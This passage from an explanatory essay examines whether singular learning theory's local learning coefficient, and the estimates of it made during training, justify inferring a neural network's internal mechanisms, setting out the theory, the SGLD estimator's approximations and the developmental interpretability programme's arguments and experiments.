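# Whether singular learning theory justifies reading a network's mechanisms from the local geometry of its loss

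## What the local learning coefficient is and how it is estimated

Singular learning theory is a branch of Bayesian statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models, such as neural networks, in which many different parameter settings produce the same predictions. Its central quantity, the learning coefficient, measures how much the parameters can vary around a good setting without the model doing noticeably worse. Since about 2023, researchers in a programme called developmental interpretability have estimated a local version of this quantity at successive checkpoints, which are copies of a network's parameters saved during training. They plot the estimates against training time and look inside the network for something new where the curve bends or flattens.

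*Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) divided the training of a language model with about 3 million parameters into five stages at the plateaus in its estimated local learning coefficient. Most of the stages coincided with changes in what the network computes, including the formation of an induction circuit, a group of attention heads that continues a pattern seen earlier in the text. From results like this, one might infer that a mechanism formed when the estimated degeneracy changed. Whether singular learning theory justifies that inference is disputed.

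A mechanism here means the set of components and intermediate variables by which a network computes something. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the word for whatever organisation of a model's internal activity produces a particular behaviour. The standard evidence for a mechanism comes from interventions such as ablation, in which a researcher removes or replaces a component's output and measures how much the loss or predictions change, to test whether the behaviour needs that component. An estimate of degeneracy is a different kind of evidence, because it comes from perturbing parameters and recording the loss, without recording what any component computes.

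### Losses, minima and singular models

A network with d parameters is a point w in a d-dimensional space, and the loss landscape assigns a loss to every point. The population loss L(w) is the average loss over the true data distribution, which nobody observes in full. The empirical loss Lₙ(w) is the average loss over n examples. The theory takes the loss to be a negative log likelihood, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. The usual training losses, cross-entropy and mean squared error, have this form. At a local minimum w*, no nearby point has a lower loss.

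Classical statistics assumes that each minimum is isolated and shaped like a bowl. To say when that holds, statisticians use the Fisher information matrix, which describes how steeply the predictions change, to second order, in each parameter direction. Murfet, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good*, write its entries as

I(w)ᵢⱼ = E[ ∂ᵢ log p(y|x,w) · ∂ⱼ log p(y|x,w) ],

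where p(y|x,w) is the probability that the model with parameters w gives to output y on input x. A model is regular if different parameters always give different distributions and this matrix is positive definite everywhere, so that every direction has some effect. Any other model is singular.

A model with only two parameters can be singular. For example, if a model predicts y = a·b·x plus noise, the settings (a, b) = (2, 3) and (6, 1) compute the same function, so they fit any data equally well. If the true slope is zero and the inputs and noise have unit variance, the loss exceeds its minimum by a²b²/2. The best parameters then form two lines, a = 0 and b = 0, which cross at the origin, where every entry of the Fisher information matrix is zero. Real networks have far more ways to change the parameters without changing the function. For feedforward networks with ReLU units, which output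 their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, Murfet and colleagues show that the Fisher information matrix is degenerate at every nontrivial setting of the weights.

The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures degeneracy, which is how much the parameters near a point can vary with little or no change in loss.

### The coefficient as a rate of shrinkage

The definition that Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, adapt from Watanabe begins with a small ball around a local minimum w*, chosen so that nothing in it has lower loss. Fix a tolerance ε and let V(ε) be the volume of those parameters in the ball whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, so does this volume, and in the limit it follows the law

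V(ε) ≈ c·ε^λ·(−log ε)^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the LLC, the integer m is the local multiplicity, and c is a positive constant. The lower λ is, the more slowly the low-loss region shrinks as the loss threshold falls, and the more degenerate the minimum is.

For the ordinary bowl, L = w₁² + w₂², the points with loss below ε fill a disc of radius √ε and area πε. The volume shrinks in proportion to ε, so λ = 1.

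For L = w₁²w₂⁴ on the square where both weights run from −1 to 1, the loss is below ε where |w₁| < √ε/w₂². The area of this region within the square is 8ε^(1/4) − 4ε^(1/2). For small ε the first term dominates, so λ is its exponent, 1/4. At ε = 0.0001 the low-loss region covers about 19% of the square, while the disc around the bowl's minimum would cover less than 0.01%.

In a regular model with d parameters, the loss rises quadratically in all d directions near its minimum, so V(ε) is proportional to ε^(d/2) and λ = d/2. The coefficient is therefore the same at every minimum and depends only on the number of parameters. In a singular model, λ can be much smaller than d/2. Murfet and colleagues describe an intermediate case in which the loss rises quadratically in d′ directions and is constant in the rest, which gives λ = d′/2. For singular models in general, 2λ need not be a whole number.

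For the toy model above, with loss a²b² on the same square, Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, finds a low-loss area of order ε^(1/2)·log(1/ε). The exponent gives a coefficient of 1/2, and the logarithm gives a multiplicity of m = 2. If the true slope were 1, the best parameters would form the smooth curve ab = 1, with no crossing, and the coefficient would still be 1/2, but m would be 1.

When the loss is a product of even powers of the coordinates, each coordinate with exponent 2k contributes the fraction 1/(2k). The smallest fraction is λ, and m is the number of coordinates that attain it. The fractions are 1/2 and 1/4 for w₁²w₂⁴, and both are 1/2 for a²b². Most losses are not products, but Hironaka's theorem on the resolution of singularities guarantees a change of coordinates that turns any analytic loss into one. This change also introduces a factor for how it stretches volume.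 If that factor has exponent h in some coordinate, that coordinate's fraction becomes (h + 1)/(2k). For the bowl, substituting w₁ = u and w₂ = uv gives u²(1 + v²) with a stretching factor |u|, so h = 1, k = 1 and λ = 1, as before. Because h and k are integers, the LLC is always a rational number.

Curvature alone does not determine the local learning coefficient. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, is zero at the origin for both w₁²w₂⁴ and a²b², although their coefficients differ by a factor of two. This is Hoogland and van Wingerden's main objection, in *You're Measuring Model Complexity Wrong* (2023), to the older practice of measuring the "flatness" of a minimum. A quadratic approximation with zero curvature predicts an infinite volume, and adding a small constant to the zero eigenvalues makes the prediction finite but still very large. The true volume depends on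 the first nonzero terms of the loss's expansion, whatever their order.

The LLC can differ even between points with the same loss. In the second example, every point on the line w₁ = 0 has exactly the same loss, but the LLC is 1/4 at the origin and 1/2 elsewhere on the line, where the loss behaves locally like a multiple of w₁².

Lau and colleagues also interpret the LLC in terms of bits. Specifying the low-loss region within the ball takes −log₂ f bits, where f is the fraction of the ball that the region fills. When m = 1, the LLC, λ, is the number of extra bits needed to halve an already small error ε. The bowl needs one extra bit per halving, and w₁²w₂⁴ needs one for every four halvings. A regular model with a million parameters would need half a million per halving.

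A smooth, invertible change of parameters leaves the exponent λ unchanged, because it changes small volumes only by bounded factors, which don't affect the exponent in the limit as ε goes to zero. Lau and colleagues point out that V(ε) itself can change at any fixed ε. They report that the estimator remained invariant in their tests on rescaled networks, but the proof covers only the limit.

### Free energy and the conditions of the theorem

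The LLC matters to a Bayesian learner because it appears in the free energy. Such a learner begins with a prior, a density φ(w) over parameters, and multiplies it by the probability that each parameter gives to the data. The result, once normalised, is the posterior. The local free energy of a region W around w* is minus the logarithm of the unnormalised posterior weight in that region:

Fₙ(W) = −log ∫ exp(−n·Lₙ(w))·φ(w) dw, with the integral taken over W.

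Lower free energy means more posterior weight. Watanabe's formula, in the local form that Lau and colleagues use, expands it for large n:

Fₙ(W) = n·Lₙ(w*) + λ·log n − (m − 1)·log log n + a remainder that stays bounded in probability.

The second term comes from the volume law. With n examples, the posterior separates parameters whose losses differ by much more than 1/n but hardly separates those that differ by less, so it concentrates roughly on the set with loss within 1/n of the minimum. The volume of this set is about n^(−λ)·(log n)^(m−1), and its negative logarithm is λ·log n − (m − 1)·log log n. In a regular model λ = d/2, and the formula reduces to the (d/2)·log n penalty of the classical Bayesian information criterion. Neural networks are not regular, which is why Murfet and colleagues call it a mathematical error to apply that criterion to them.

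The first two terms can favor different regions. At a million examples, log n is about 13.8, so an LLC higher by 50 adds about 690 to a region's free energy. A loss only about 0.0007 lower per example is enough to offset this. As n grows, the loss term grows faster than the LLC term, and the posterior can move abruptly from a degenerate region to a more accurate, less degenerate one. The idea that learning happens in stages comes from these shifts.

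The formula is a theorem, and it holds under conditions:

- The loss is a negative log likelihood for independent samples from one distribution, the parameters lie in a bounded region, and the log likelihood ratio is an analytic function of them, which means that a convergent power series describes it near every point.
- The point w* is a local minimum of the population loss, and no other minimiser in the region is more degenerate.
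- The prior gives positive density to w*.
- The model has relatively finite variance. All the best parameters in the region give the same distribution, and the average log likelihood ratio between the best parameters and any other w is at least a fixed multiple of that ratio's average square.
- The number of examples n goes to infinity while the model and the region stay fixed.

Networks built from ReLU units fail the analyticity condition as written, because a ReLU has a corner at zero. Lau and colleagues stress that the conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and that mathematicians can often relax them case by case. Relatively finite variance holds automatically when the model can represent the true distribution exactly, as it can when another network of the same architecture generated the labels. Lau and colleagues say it is unclear how reasonable this assumption is for real data.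 Language models raise a further difficulty, because their training loss adds up predictions on overlapping stretches of the same text and so is not strictly a likelihood of independent samples. Hoogland and colleagues compared estimates under this loss with estimates under a proper likelihood and found little difference.

The requirement about n is harder to check because the formula gives no minimum value for n. The remainder stays bounded as n grows, but it isn't guaranteed to be small compared with λ·log n at a given n. Log n also grows slowly, rising from 13.8 to 20.7 as n increases from a million to a billion.

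### From the theorem to an estimate

Drop the smaller terms of the free energy formula, rearrange, and an ideal estimator appears:

λ ≈ [Fₙ(W) − n·Lₙ(w*)] / log n.

Nobody can compute this for a network, because Fₙ is an integral over a region with as many dimensions as the network has parameters. Lau and colleagues get a usable estimate through a series of substitutions, and theory supports some of them much better than others.

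They begin with the region. Samplers handle hard boundaries badly, so a Gaussian pull towards w* takes the place of the ball, and the distribution to sample becomes

p(w) ∝ exp( −nβ·Lₙ(w) − (γ/2)·‖w − w*‖² ).

The localization strength γ sets how strongly the pull holds samples near w*. The product nβ multiplies the loss, so larger values make the sampling more sensitive to small differences in loss. Lau and colleagues call β alone the inverse temperature. Replacing the ball's hard boundary with this pull gives a free energy with its own coefficient in front of log n. Lau and colleagues conjecture that this coefficient equals the LLC for suitable γ, but they neither prove this nor determine which values of γ are suitable.

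The integral itself goes next. Watanabe showed in 2013 that the average of n·Lₙ(w), taken over the posterior at β = 1/log n, has the same two leading terms as the free energy. An average is something a sampler can supply. Putting it in place of Fₙ gives the estimator:

λ̂ = nβ·[ E Lₙ(w) − Lₙ(w*) ], with β = 1/log n.

The estimate is the average rise in loss when the parameters are perturbed according to the localized posterior, multiplied by nβ. This replacement has been proven only for the softened free energy. The proof includes a random error of order √(λ·log n), which shrinks relative to λ·log n only in proportion to 1/√(log n).

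The volume law explains why an average loss depends on the exponent λ. If the volume with excess loss below ε grows as ε^λ, then the amount of volume near excess loss ε is proportional to ε^(λ−1), and the sampled distribution weights it by exp(−nβε). The mean of ε under that weighting is exactly λ/(nβ), so multiplying it by nβ gives λ. Murfet and colleagues express the same fact by saying that a small increase in the posterior's temperature raises the total error by λ times that increase.

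The calculation also puts the sampled losses about λ/(nβ) above the minimum. The estimate equals the LLC only if the volume already follows its limiting law at that height. With a million examples and β = 1/log n, nβ is about 72,000, so for a coefficient of 100 the sampled losses are about 0.0014 above the minimum. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) describes the choice of nβ as a trade-off. A larger value keeps the sampling local and lowers the bias, but the sampler moves less and its averages are noisier. If nβ is too small, the sampler may cross into a neighbouring basin, and the estimate is then no longer local.

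Localization has an effect of its own, which a bowl makes explicit. In a direction where the loss is ½h·w², the sampled distribution has variance 1/(nβh + γ), and the direction contributes

½ · nβh / (nβh + γ)

to the estimate. A direction whose curvature h is well above γ/(nβ) counts for nearly one half, as the theory requires. One whose curvature is well below that threshold counts for almost nothing, although in the limit of small ε it too should count for one half. The estimate thus depends on the sampler's settings, while the LLC, as Hoogland and van Wingerden point out, does not.

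### Sampling with noisy gradients

Exact sampling from this distribution is out of reach for a large network, and even the standard approximate methods need the gradient over the whole dataset at each step. Lau and colleagues use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), a method of Welling and Teh from 2011. It resembles stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the procedure that trains the network, with two additions. Starting from w*, each update is

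w ← w + (η/2)·[ nβ·g + γ·(w* − w) ] + Gaussian noise of variance η,

where η is the step size and g is the gradient of the average log likelihood on a small random batch of examples. The gradient pushes the sample downhill in loss, the γ term draws it back to the start, and the noise keeps it wandering. After discarding an initial stretch, the burn-in, one averages the loss over the remaining steps. To save computation Lau and colleagues reuse the batch losses from the gradient calculation in place of the loss on the full dataset.

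The sampling step has the weakest theoretical support. Classical samplers of this family accept or reject each proposed step to cancel the error introduced by a finite step size, but SGLD omits this check. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026), which adapts the estimator to agents trained by trial and error, concludes that it probably keeps a bias that depends on the step size, however long the chain runs. The same paper notes that convergence theorems for SGLD exist but rest on assumptions that networks of interest typically violate. In *From Global to Local*, Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) grant that such samplers lack guarantees but argue that they still recover real information about the neighbourhood of a point, though no theory yet explains why. In their comparison of five samplers on networks whose true coefficient can be computed, a variant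 of SGLD that rescales the step in each direction did best.

The starting point is also an approximation. The theory requires a minimum of the population loss, but in practice the estimate starts from the parameters at which training stopped, which at best minimise the empirical loss. The same data are used both to find this point and to measure the loss around it. Lau and colleagues saw no harm from this in linear networks. The formula also returns a number at a checkpoint halfway through training, even though there may be no minimum of either loss nearby.

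The estimator has to be tuned, and Lau and colleagues found the step size to be the most important setting. A step size that is too small keeps the chain from spreading out in the time available, which gives an underestimate, while one that is too large makes the chain unstable, which gives an overestimate or no finite number. As a diagnostic, they compute the acceptance rate that a classical sampler would have had, and aim for 0.9 to 0.95. They advise lengthening the chain until the recorded loss stops rising, because even a slow rise can mean a serious underestimate. If the chain moves to a point with lower loss than its start, the estimate comes out negative, which is impossible for a true LLC. A larger γ prevents this, but if γ is too large, its effect obscures that of the loss.

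Practice on large models has moved some way from these recommendations. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) applies the estimator to Pythia, an openly released family of language models, and perturbs either a single attention head or the full model. The table compares the paper's sampler with the one Lau and colleagues used on deep linear networks, which have no nonlinear units.

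| | Deep linear networks | Pythia, one attention head | Pythia, full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| nβ | about 8,700 to 72,000 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| Localization γ | 1.0 | 0.012 | 0.100 |
| Curvature threshold γ/(nβ) | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 0.007 | 0.056 |
| Updates per chain | 10,000 to 50,000 | 160 | 210 |
| Updates in the average | last 10% | all, burn-in included | all, burn-in included |

The value nβ = 1.77 does not approximate the theoretical prescription. Setting β = 1/log n gives nβ = n/log n, which is at least about 2.72 for any n above 1 and would be about 26 for the 128 strings in the Pythia dataset. If a region had a true coefficient of 100, the volume law would place the average loss 56 above the minimum when sampling at 1.77, whereas a uniform guess among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of about 11. The limiting law cannot hold that far above the minimum. Losses differ between the two studies,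 so their curvature thresholds are not strictly comparable, but a gap of two to three orders of magnitude makes it unlikely that the two samplers measure the same thing. Including the burn-in also lowers an estimate whenever the loss is still rising from its starting value. The Pythia numbers can still be useful as measurements, but a theorem about ε going to zero lends them little direct support.

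An estimate can be checked against the true value only for models whose exact coefficient has been derived. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) lists the families of such models, including mixture models, three-layer perceptrons, restricted Boltzmann machines, factor analysis and deep linear networks, but not transformers. It also adds a method for any polynomial loss in two parameters. Lau and colleagues found that their estimates agreed well with known values in linear networks of up to 100 million parameters. They had no known value for ResNet18, an image classifier, so they relied on relative values, holding the sampler's settings fixed while they varied one feature of training at a time.

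Hoogland and van Wingerden therefore want the estimator to preserve order, so that a higher estimate means a higher coefficient, even if the estimates are biased. For a curve over training, that order must hold between checkpoints under a single group of settings, although the geometry those settings must suit changes during training. Even among linear networks of similar size, Lau and colleagues found that one fixed step size gave widely varying acceptance rates, because local geometry differs so much between models and between neighbourhoods. The Pythia study calibrated its settings for attention heads at a single checkpoint (2,000) and scaled them by hand for the larger parts of the network.

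## The case for reading structure from degeneracy

Most of the case for treating these estimates as evidence about mechanisms comes from Timaeus, a research organisation that applies singular learning theory to AI safety, and from the University of Melbourne. Murfet, Hoogland, Wei and Lau are among the researchers involved. Hoogland described their central idea to the podcast host Filan, in *Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory*: the geometry of the loss landscape carries a great deal of information about a model's internal structure, and researchers can build tools to probe it. The argument has four steps:

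1. As data grow, the posterior of a singular model moves in stages. The loss and the LLC of the competing regions determine when it moves.
2. The critical points of the loss, where its gradient is zero, organise training by SGD in the same way, so a training run also moves in stages.
3. An LLC estimate at a checkpoint measures the degeneracy that matters for those stages.
4. Degeneracy reflects how a network implements its function, so a change in degeneracy marks a change in implementation.

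Watanabe's free energy formula supports step 1. For the other three steps, proponents rely on analogies, experiments and, for step 4, a mathematical result about Turing machines.

### How the posterior moves in stages

Proponents call the posterior's successive shifts towards lower loss and higher LLC the singular learning process. In *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, Murfet illustrated it for Filan with a loss that has three minima. The loss rises as a sum of eight squares near the highest minimum, nine near the next and ten near the lowest, so their LLCs are 4, 4.5 and 5. Each lower minimum fits the data better but constrains more of the parameters.

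Now take two regions, A and B, where A has a loss higher by 0.01 and an LLC lower by 5. If we keep only the first two terms of the free energy formula, the posterior odds of A over B are

exp(5·ln n − 0.01·n).

The odds are even when 0.01·n = 5·ln n, which happens near n = 4,170.

| Examples n | Cost of A's higher loss, 0.01·n | Cost of B's higher LLC, 5·ln n | Posterior odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 34.5 | about 45 billion to 1 for A |
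| 3,500 | 35 | 40.8 | about 330 to 1 for A |
| 4,170 | 41.7 | 41.7 | even |
| 5,000 | 50 | 42.6 | about 1,700 to 1 for B |

While the two regions stay the same, the changing weight of the evidence alone moves the posterior from almost entirely in region A to almost entirely in region B within 1,500 examples.

Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) give the general condition in their position paper, *You Are What You Eat*. The simpler region wins while n/log n is below the difference in LLC divided by the difference in loss, a ratio that is 500 here. They assume that the smaller terms of the two expansions cancel. If those terms instead differed by 10, the switch would come near 3,000 or near 5,300 examples, depending on the sign. In his interview with Filan, Murfet accepted a more serious possibility, that unknown lower-order terms could prevent the predicted transitions from happening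 at all in real systems, even small ones. His group therefore looked for the transitions in experiments.

The first two terms also allow switches only toward a higher LLC. If two regions have equal loss, these terms favor the more degenerate one at every n, so a switch to a lower LLC depends on the smaller terms. Suppose a region has the same loss as its rival and an LLC lower by 1, but the prior gives it so little weight that its free energy starts 7 higher. It overtakes the rival once ln n exceeds 7, at about 1,100 examples. This matters for interpreting real curves because the estimated LLC falls during some of the stages that Hoogland and colleagues identified in transformers. They note that lower-order terms can affect which region is preferred and that moving from simple to complex is not the only possible dynamic.

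*Thermodynamic Response Functions in Singular Bayesian Models* (2026) reports experiments on three small Bayesian models, including a regression whose matrix can lose rank and a network with ten hidden units. The experiments raised the inverse temperature, which strengthens the influence of the data much as extra examples would. In all three models, the susceptibilities, which measure how strongly posterior averages respond to a small change, peaked near transitions between different posterior structures. This is good evidence that such transitions exist. However, in the regression and the network, the posterior dropped redundant parts as the data's influence grew, so these cases do not illustrate the move from simple to complex in the two-region example.

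### From the posterior to a training run

SGD moves a single point through parameter space, whereas the posterior is a distribution over the whole space. In 2025 Hoogland restricted the term "developmental interpretability" to a method that deals with this difference openly. Other researchers had begun to use the term for any study of how structure forms during training, which does not need singular learning theory. Hoogland's narrower version has three moves:

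- **SGD to Bayes.** Model SGD, which is easy to run and hard to describe theoretically, as an idealised Bayesian learner, which is hard to run and easy to describe.
- **Invoke the theory.** Use singular learning theory to predict stages in the idealised process and to design measurements of it.
- **Back to SGD.** Apply the predictions and measurements to networks trained by SGD, in order to find developmental changes and interpret them.

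On this account, the Bayesian learner is an idealised model of training, like those physicists use, and its value depends on what it helps researchers find. Murfet told Filan that nobody has rigorously justified inferring what happens with more training steps from what happens with more samples. He described the inference as a prediction one might make if the two processes are similar, and then check.

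Proponents have reasons to expect the similarity. *Towards Developmental Interpretability* (Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues, 2023), the post that founded the programme, distinguishes two kinds of "phase transition": sudden changes in the posterior as data grow, and sudden changes in a network during training. It notes that physics has no meaningful notion of a phase transition for an individual particle, the closest analogue of a single SGD run. It then argues that the two kinds of transition have a common cause, because the geometry of the loss landscape shapes both the path of SGD and the phases of the posterior. The post cites a toy model of superposition as a case where researchers have checked the details by hand, and conjectures that most of what are called phase transitions in training are also phase transitions in the theory's sense.

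Hoogland and colleagues also give an argument for step 2 that does not use the posterior. They treat training as a noisy dynamical system in which the population loss is a potential, the surface that the system tends to descend. Mathematicians who work on bifurcation theory, which studies such systems, have long known that degenerate points of a potential can produce development in stages, and biologists have observed the same connection in living systems. If this argument holds, degeneracy could organise training by SGD even where Bayesian learning is a poor model of it. The predictions would differ, though, because bifurcation theory concentrates on degeneracy at the boundaries between stages, while Hoogland and colleagues track how degeneracy changes during a stage.

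Their rule for dividing a training run into stages follows from the Bayesian picture. The LLC should stay roughly constant while the posterior is concentrated around one minimum and change as the posterior moves to another. Plateaus in the LLC curve mark the boundaries, and the rises and falls between them are the stages. To find the plateaus, they smooth the curve, differentiate it with respect to the logarithm of training time, and look for where the derivative is close to zero.

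Murfet expects this rule to work less well for a large model as a whole, because it learns many things at once. In the example he gave Filan, one part of a network may have reached a critical point while another is still memorising the names of American presidents, so the overall curve never flattens. He concludes that most transitions, if they exist, are local to some of the weights and some of the data. That would explain why the loss curves of large models look smooth. It also makes the hypothesis harder to refute with a curve for the whole model, since the curve could be smooth whether there are many local transitions or none.

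### Instruments for reading the geometry

If transitions are local, researchers need local measurements. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) introduced two. One freezes every weight outside a chosen component, such as an attention head, and estimates the LLC of that component alone. The other replaces the training data with a different dataset, such as one that is mostly code, and estimates how constrained the weights are on those inputs.

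Step 3 requires such estimates to track real degeneracy, and Murfet has become more confident that they do. He told Filan that he was at first extremely pessimistic about estimating the LLC in models with a hundred million parameters, because he doubts that anyone will ever sample accurately from the posterior of a large network. Results on deep linear networks suggested to him that the LLC may depend on a few robust features of the posterior, which a crude sampler can pick up even though it misses most of the detail. For language models, he said that researchers have basically no idea whether the absolute values are right, and that he trusts changes in the estimate more. The LLC is undefined at checkpoints that are not minima. To justify estimating it there, Hoogland and colleagues rely on earlier work that found the estimator reliable during training, and on their own finding that a strong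 enough localization γ gives stable numbers.

Proponents use a collection of instruments that includes the LLC, its refined versions and the susceptibilities. They call it "spectroscopy", after the method physicists use to infer a material's microscopic structure from the light it emits or absorbs. A network's susceptibility measures how much some posterior average changes when the data shifts slightly, just as a material's magnetic susceptibility measures how much its magnetisation changes in a small magnetic field.

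Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, define this for a component C and a single prediction, a token y that follows a context x:

χ = −Cov[ φ_C(w), ℓ_xy(w) − L(w) ].

Here φ_C is the rise in loss when only the weights of C move, ℓ_xy is the loss on that one prediction, and the covariance is taken over parameters sampled from the posterior. The minus sign makes χ negative when giving the prediction more weight in the data would lower the average of φ_C. This happens, for example, when the weight changes in C that raise the overall loss raise the loss on this prediction even more. The covariance is then positive, and the extra weight would shift the posterior away from those changes. Repeating the calculation for many components and tokens gives a matrix showing which parts of the network respond to which kinds of data, whereas the LLC alone gives one number per checkpoint.

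Part of this response might come from perturbing the weights, regardless of the shape of the loss. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) tests this by setting nβ to zero, which removes the loss from the sampling and leaves only Gaussian noise around the checkpoint. With noise alone, the susceptibilities of a network's 32 components correlated very strongly with one another. Including the loss made the components easier to tell apart. The shape of the loss landscape therefore adds information about differences between components, although this comparison cannot show what any of them computes.

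*Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026), a paper from outside the programme, points out that a susceptibility is an average over a localised posterior around the current parameters and does not measure what the network would do if training continued. Anyone who uses susceptibilities to explain development under SGD therefore still needs step 2.

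### Why geometry might reflect implementation

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues place degeneracy in the middle of a longer chain. Structure in the data shapes the geometry of the loss landscape, the geometry shapes the course of training, and training produces the internal structure that determines how the network generalises. The first link holds almost by definition, because the population loss is an average over the data distribution. Changing the distribution therefore changes the loss and the LLC at each minimum.

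The argument for the later links relies on examples. Deep linear networks learn the strongest correlations between inputs and outputs first. Small language models learn pairs of adjacent words, then longer phrases, then induction and the matching of nested parentheses. On this view, the "deeper" a pattern is, meaning the more of the variation in the data it explains, the earlier and more robustly the network learns it. The examples fit the chain, but they also fit other explanations. For instance, a network might learn common patterns first simply because they dominate the gradient.

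Step 4 needs a more specific reason why degeneracy should reveal an algorithm. Wang and Murfet argue that some weight changes don't affect the output, that others can be offset by changes elsewhere, and that which changes these are depends on how the parts of the algorithm work together. The hypothesis that the local posterior therefore encodes a network's internal structure is called structural Bayesianism.

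### Programs as singularities

*Programs as Singularities* (Murfet and Troiani, 2025) is the most direct attempt to derive step 4. It is about Turing machines rather than neural networks. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that follows a table of instructions. For each combination of internal state and tape symbol, the table specifies what to write, which state to enter next and which way to move. A universal machine can simulate any Turing machine by reading that machine's table from a separate description tape.

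A table of instructions is discrete, so it has no landscape around it. Murfet and Troiani create one by giving the universal machine some probability of misreading each entry. Those probabilities are continuous parameters, and an ordinary program is the point where they are all zero. For a program that solves its task, the excess loss nearby lies between two constant multiples of

H(w) = E_x[ P(wrong answer on x)² ],

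so H has the same LLC as the loss.

Suppose that the machine misreads entry i with a small probability wᵢ. To first order, the chance of a wrong answer on input x is the sum of gᵢ(x)·wᵢ over all entries, where gᵢ(x) counts the ways in which a single misreading of entry i makes the answer on x wrong. Squaring this sum and averaging over inputs gives

H(w) ≈ Σᵢⱼ wᵢ·wⱼ·E_x[ gᵢ(x)·gⱼ(x) ].

The curvature of the landscape thus reflects which entries of the program cause errors on the same inputs. If misreading two entries causes errors on the same inputs in the same proportion, H is flat to second order along some combination of the two. The Hessian is invertible only if every entry influences the answers independently. Murfet and Troiani prove a similar relation for the higher terms of the expansion, which describe the effects of several misreadings at once.

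They work this out for a machine that accepts a string of As and Bs if it contains an A, which they run for two steps on the six strings of one or two letters. There are 30 possible kinds of misreading, and 24 of them never change an answer on their own. The other six give only four curved directions, because three of them cause errors only on the input BA. Two of these concern the instruction to move right after reading B, and the third concerns the instruction to accept on reading A. The machine has to follow these two instructions in sequence to answer correctly on BA, so the flat directions reflect a real feature of the program.

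Robustness to errors also limits the LLC. If a program still gives the right answer after any k misreadings, the low-order terms of H vanish, and its LLC is at most d/(2(k+1)), where d is the number of directions. The example machine tolerates any single misreading among the 24 harmless kinds. If only those kinds can occur, its LLC is at most 6, half that of a regular model with 24 parameters.

Two programs can give identical answers and still have different LLCs. Because their losses are equal on every dataset, the leading difference between their free energies is the difference in LLC times log n. With a difference of 1 and 10,000 examples, a Bayesian learner's posterior would favor the more degenerate program by about 10,000 to 1, ignoring smaller terms, even though the programs' outputs are the same. This is the strongest argument for step 4, since it shows in a precise setting that degeneracy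 can depend on the algorithm as well as the function.

The result depends heavily on the setting. A different universal machine would give the same program a different geometry. Murfet and Troiani describe one that recognises part of a program and looks up its result in a table instead of running it, so the geometry doesn't reflect the structure of that part. They say that most ways of making programs continuous would give no deep relation between geometry and structure, and that they designed theirs to give one. They know of no general formal definition of a program's "internal structure", so their evidence consists of examples.

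Nobody designed the weights of a neural network to have this property. Murfet and Troiani reply that changing a weight is also a small, local change to the algorithm, comparable to misreading one entry of a table. They present the extension to networks as a hypothesis. It would also have to hold with less detail, because their theorem relates error patterns to the full expansion of H, and an LLC curve reduces that expansion to one number.

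### An intervention

If geometry encodes structure, deliberately changing the geometry should change the structure that forms. Wang and Murfet tested this by using susceptibilities to choose training data. They built on a 2025 result from Baker and colleagues, who found that one direction in the susceptibility matrix of a language model with 3 million parameters linked induction patterns in text to the induction circuit. The circuit formed earlier when Wang and Murfet gave more weight to the tokens at one end of that direction, and formed later or not at all when they gave those tokens less weight.

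In their other experiment, Wang and Murfet trained transformers to classify strings of brackets, on data that two rules fit perfectly. One rule requires the brackets to nest properly, and the other requires only equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. They calculated which training examples would raise the LLC of one solution relative to the other. When they retrained models on data reweighted accordingly, the proportion that learned each rule shifted.

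This intervention is better evidence than a coincidence in time, and it began from quantities that the theory defines. But the result may have a simpler explanation. Extra weight on induction tokens also increases the gradient toward an induction circuit, so one would expect the circuit to form earlier on almost any account of training. A simpler explanation is harder to find for the bracket experiment, because both rules already had perfect training accuracy. But Wang and Murfet's method picked out strings that almost nest or almost balance, and a researcher trying to separate the two rules might have chosen such strings without any theory.

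### How strongly proponents state the claim

Proponents' published claims are more cautious than a summary of the four steps might suggest. Wang and Murfet write in a footnote that the match between SGD and the posterior "remains a hypothesis rather than a theorem". *Towards Spectroscopy* calls the encoding of internal structure in the loss landscape a "key hypothesis". Even the founding post claimed only that enough of a network's knowledge might emerge in phase transitions to make them a useful way to organise interpretability. It listed testing this among its immediate priorities.

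The wording of this claim has varied. *Stagewise Development in Neural Networks*, a post that accompanied the 2024 work on transformers, said that researchers can discover developmental stages by probing the local geometry of the loss, whatever the model or data. In the preprint's title, degeneracy "drives" stagewise development, and the introduction reported preliminary evidence for a fundamental link. The title of the journal version, *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2025), replaced "drives" with "and", and the abstract claims "suggestive evidence" that the two are linked.

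The proponents are therefore defending something closer to a claim about where to look for mechanisms. The claim that a change in the LLC must correspond to a new mechanism is stronger than anything in these publications, so refuting it would not refute most of their position. Hoogland told Filan that the aim is to find changes in geometry that correlate with changes in the algorithm. His example was a circuit for matching nested brackets and quotation marks. Refined LLC estimates had suggested that information was moving from the first layer of a small language model to the second, and his team then used ablations to check that the attention heads in the two layers worked together.

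## The case that the theory says too little about neural networks

Singular learning theory covers any model whose parameters are redundant in certain ways, and neural networks are only one example. Most of its skeptics accept Watanabe's theorems but doubt that results this general, about an ideal learner with unlimited data, reveal much about networks in particular.

### Skalse's polynomials

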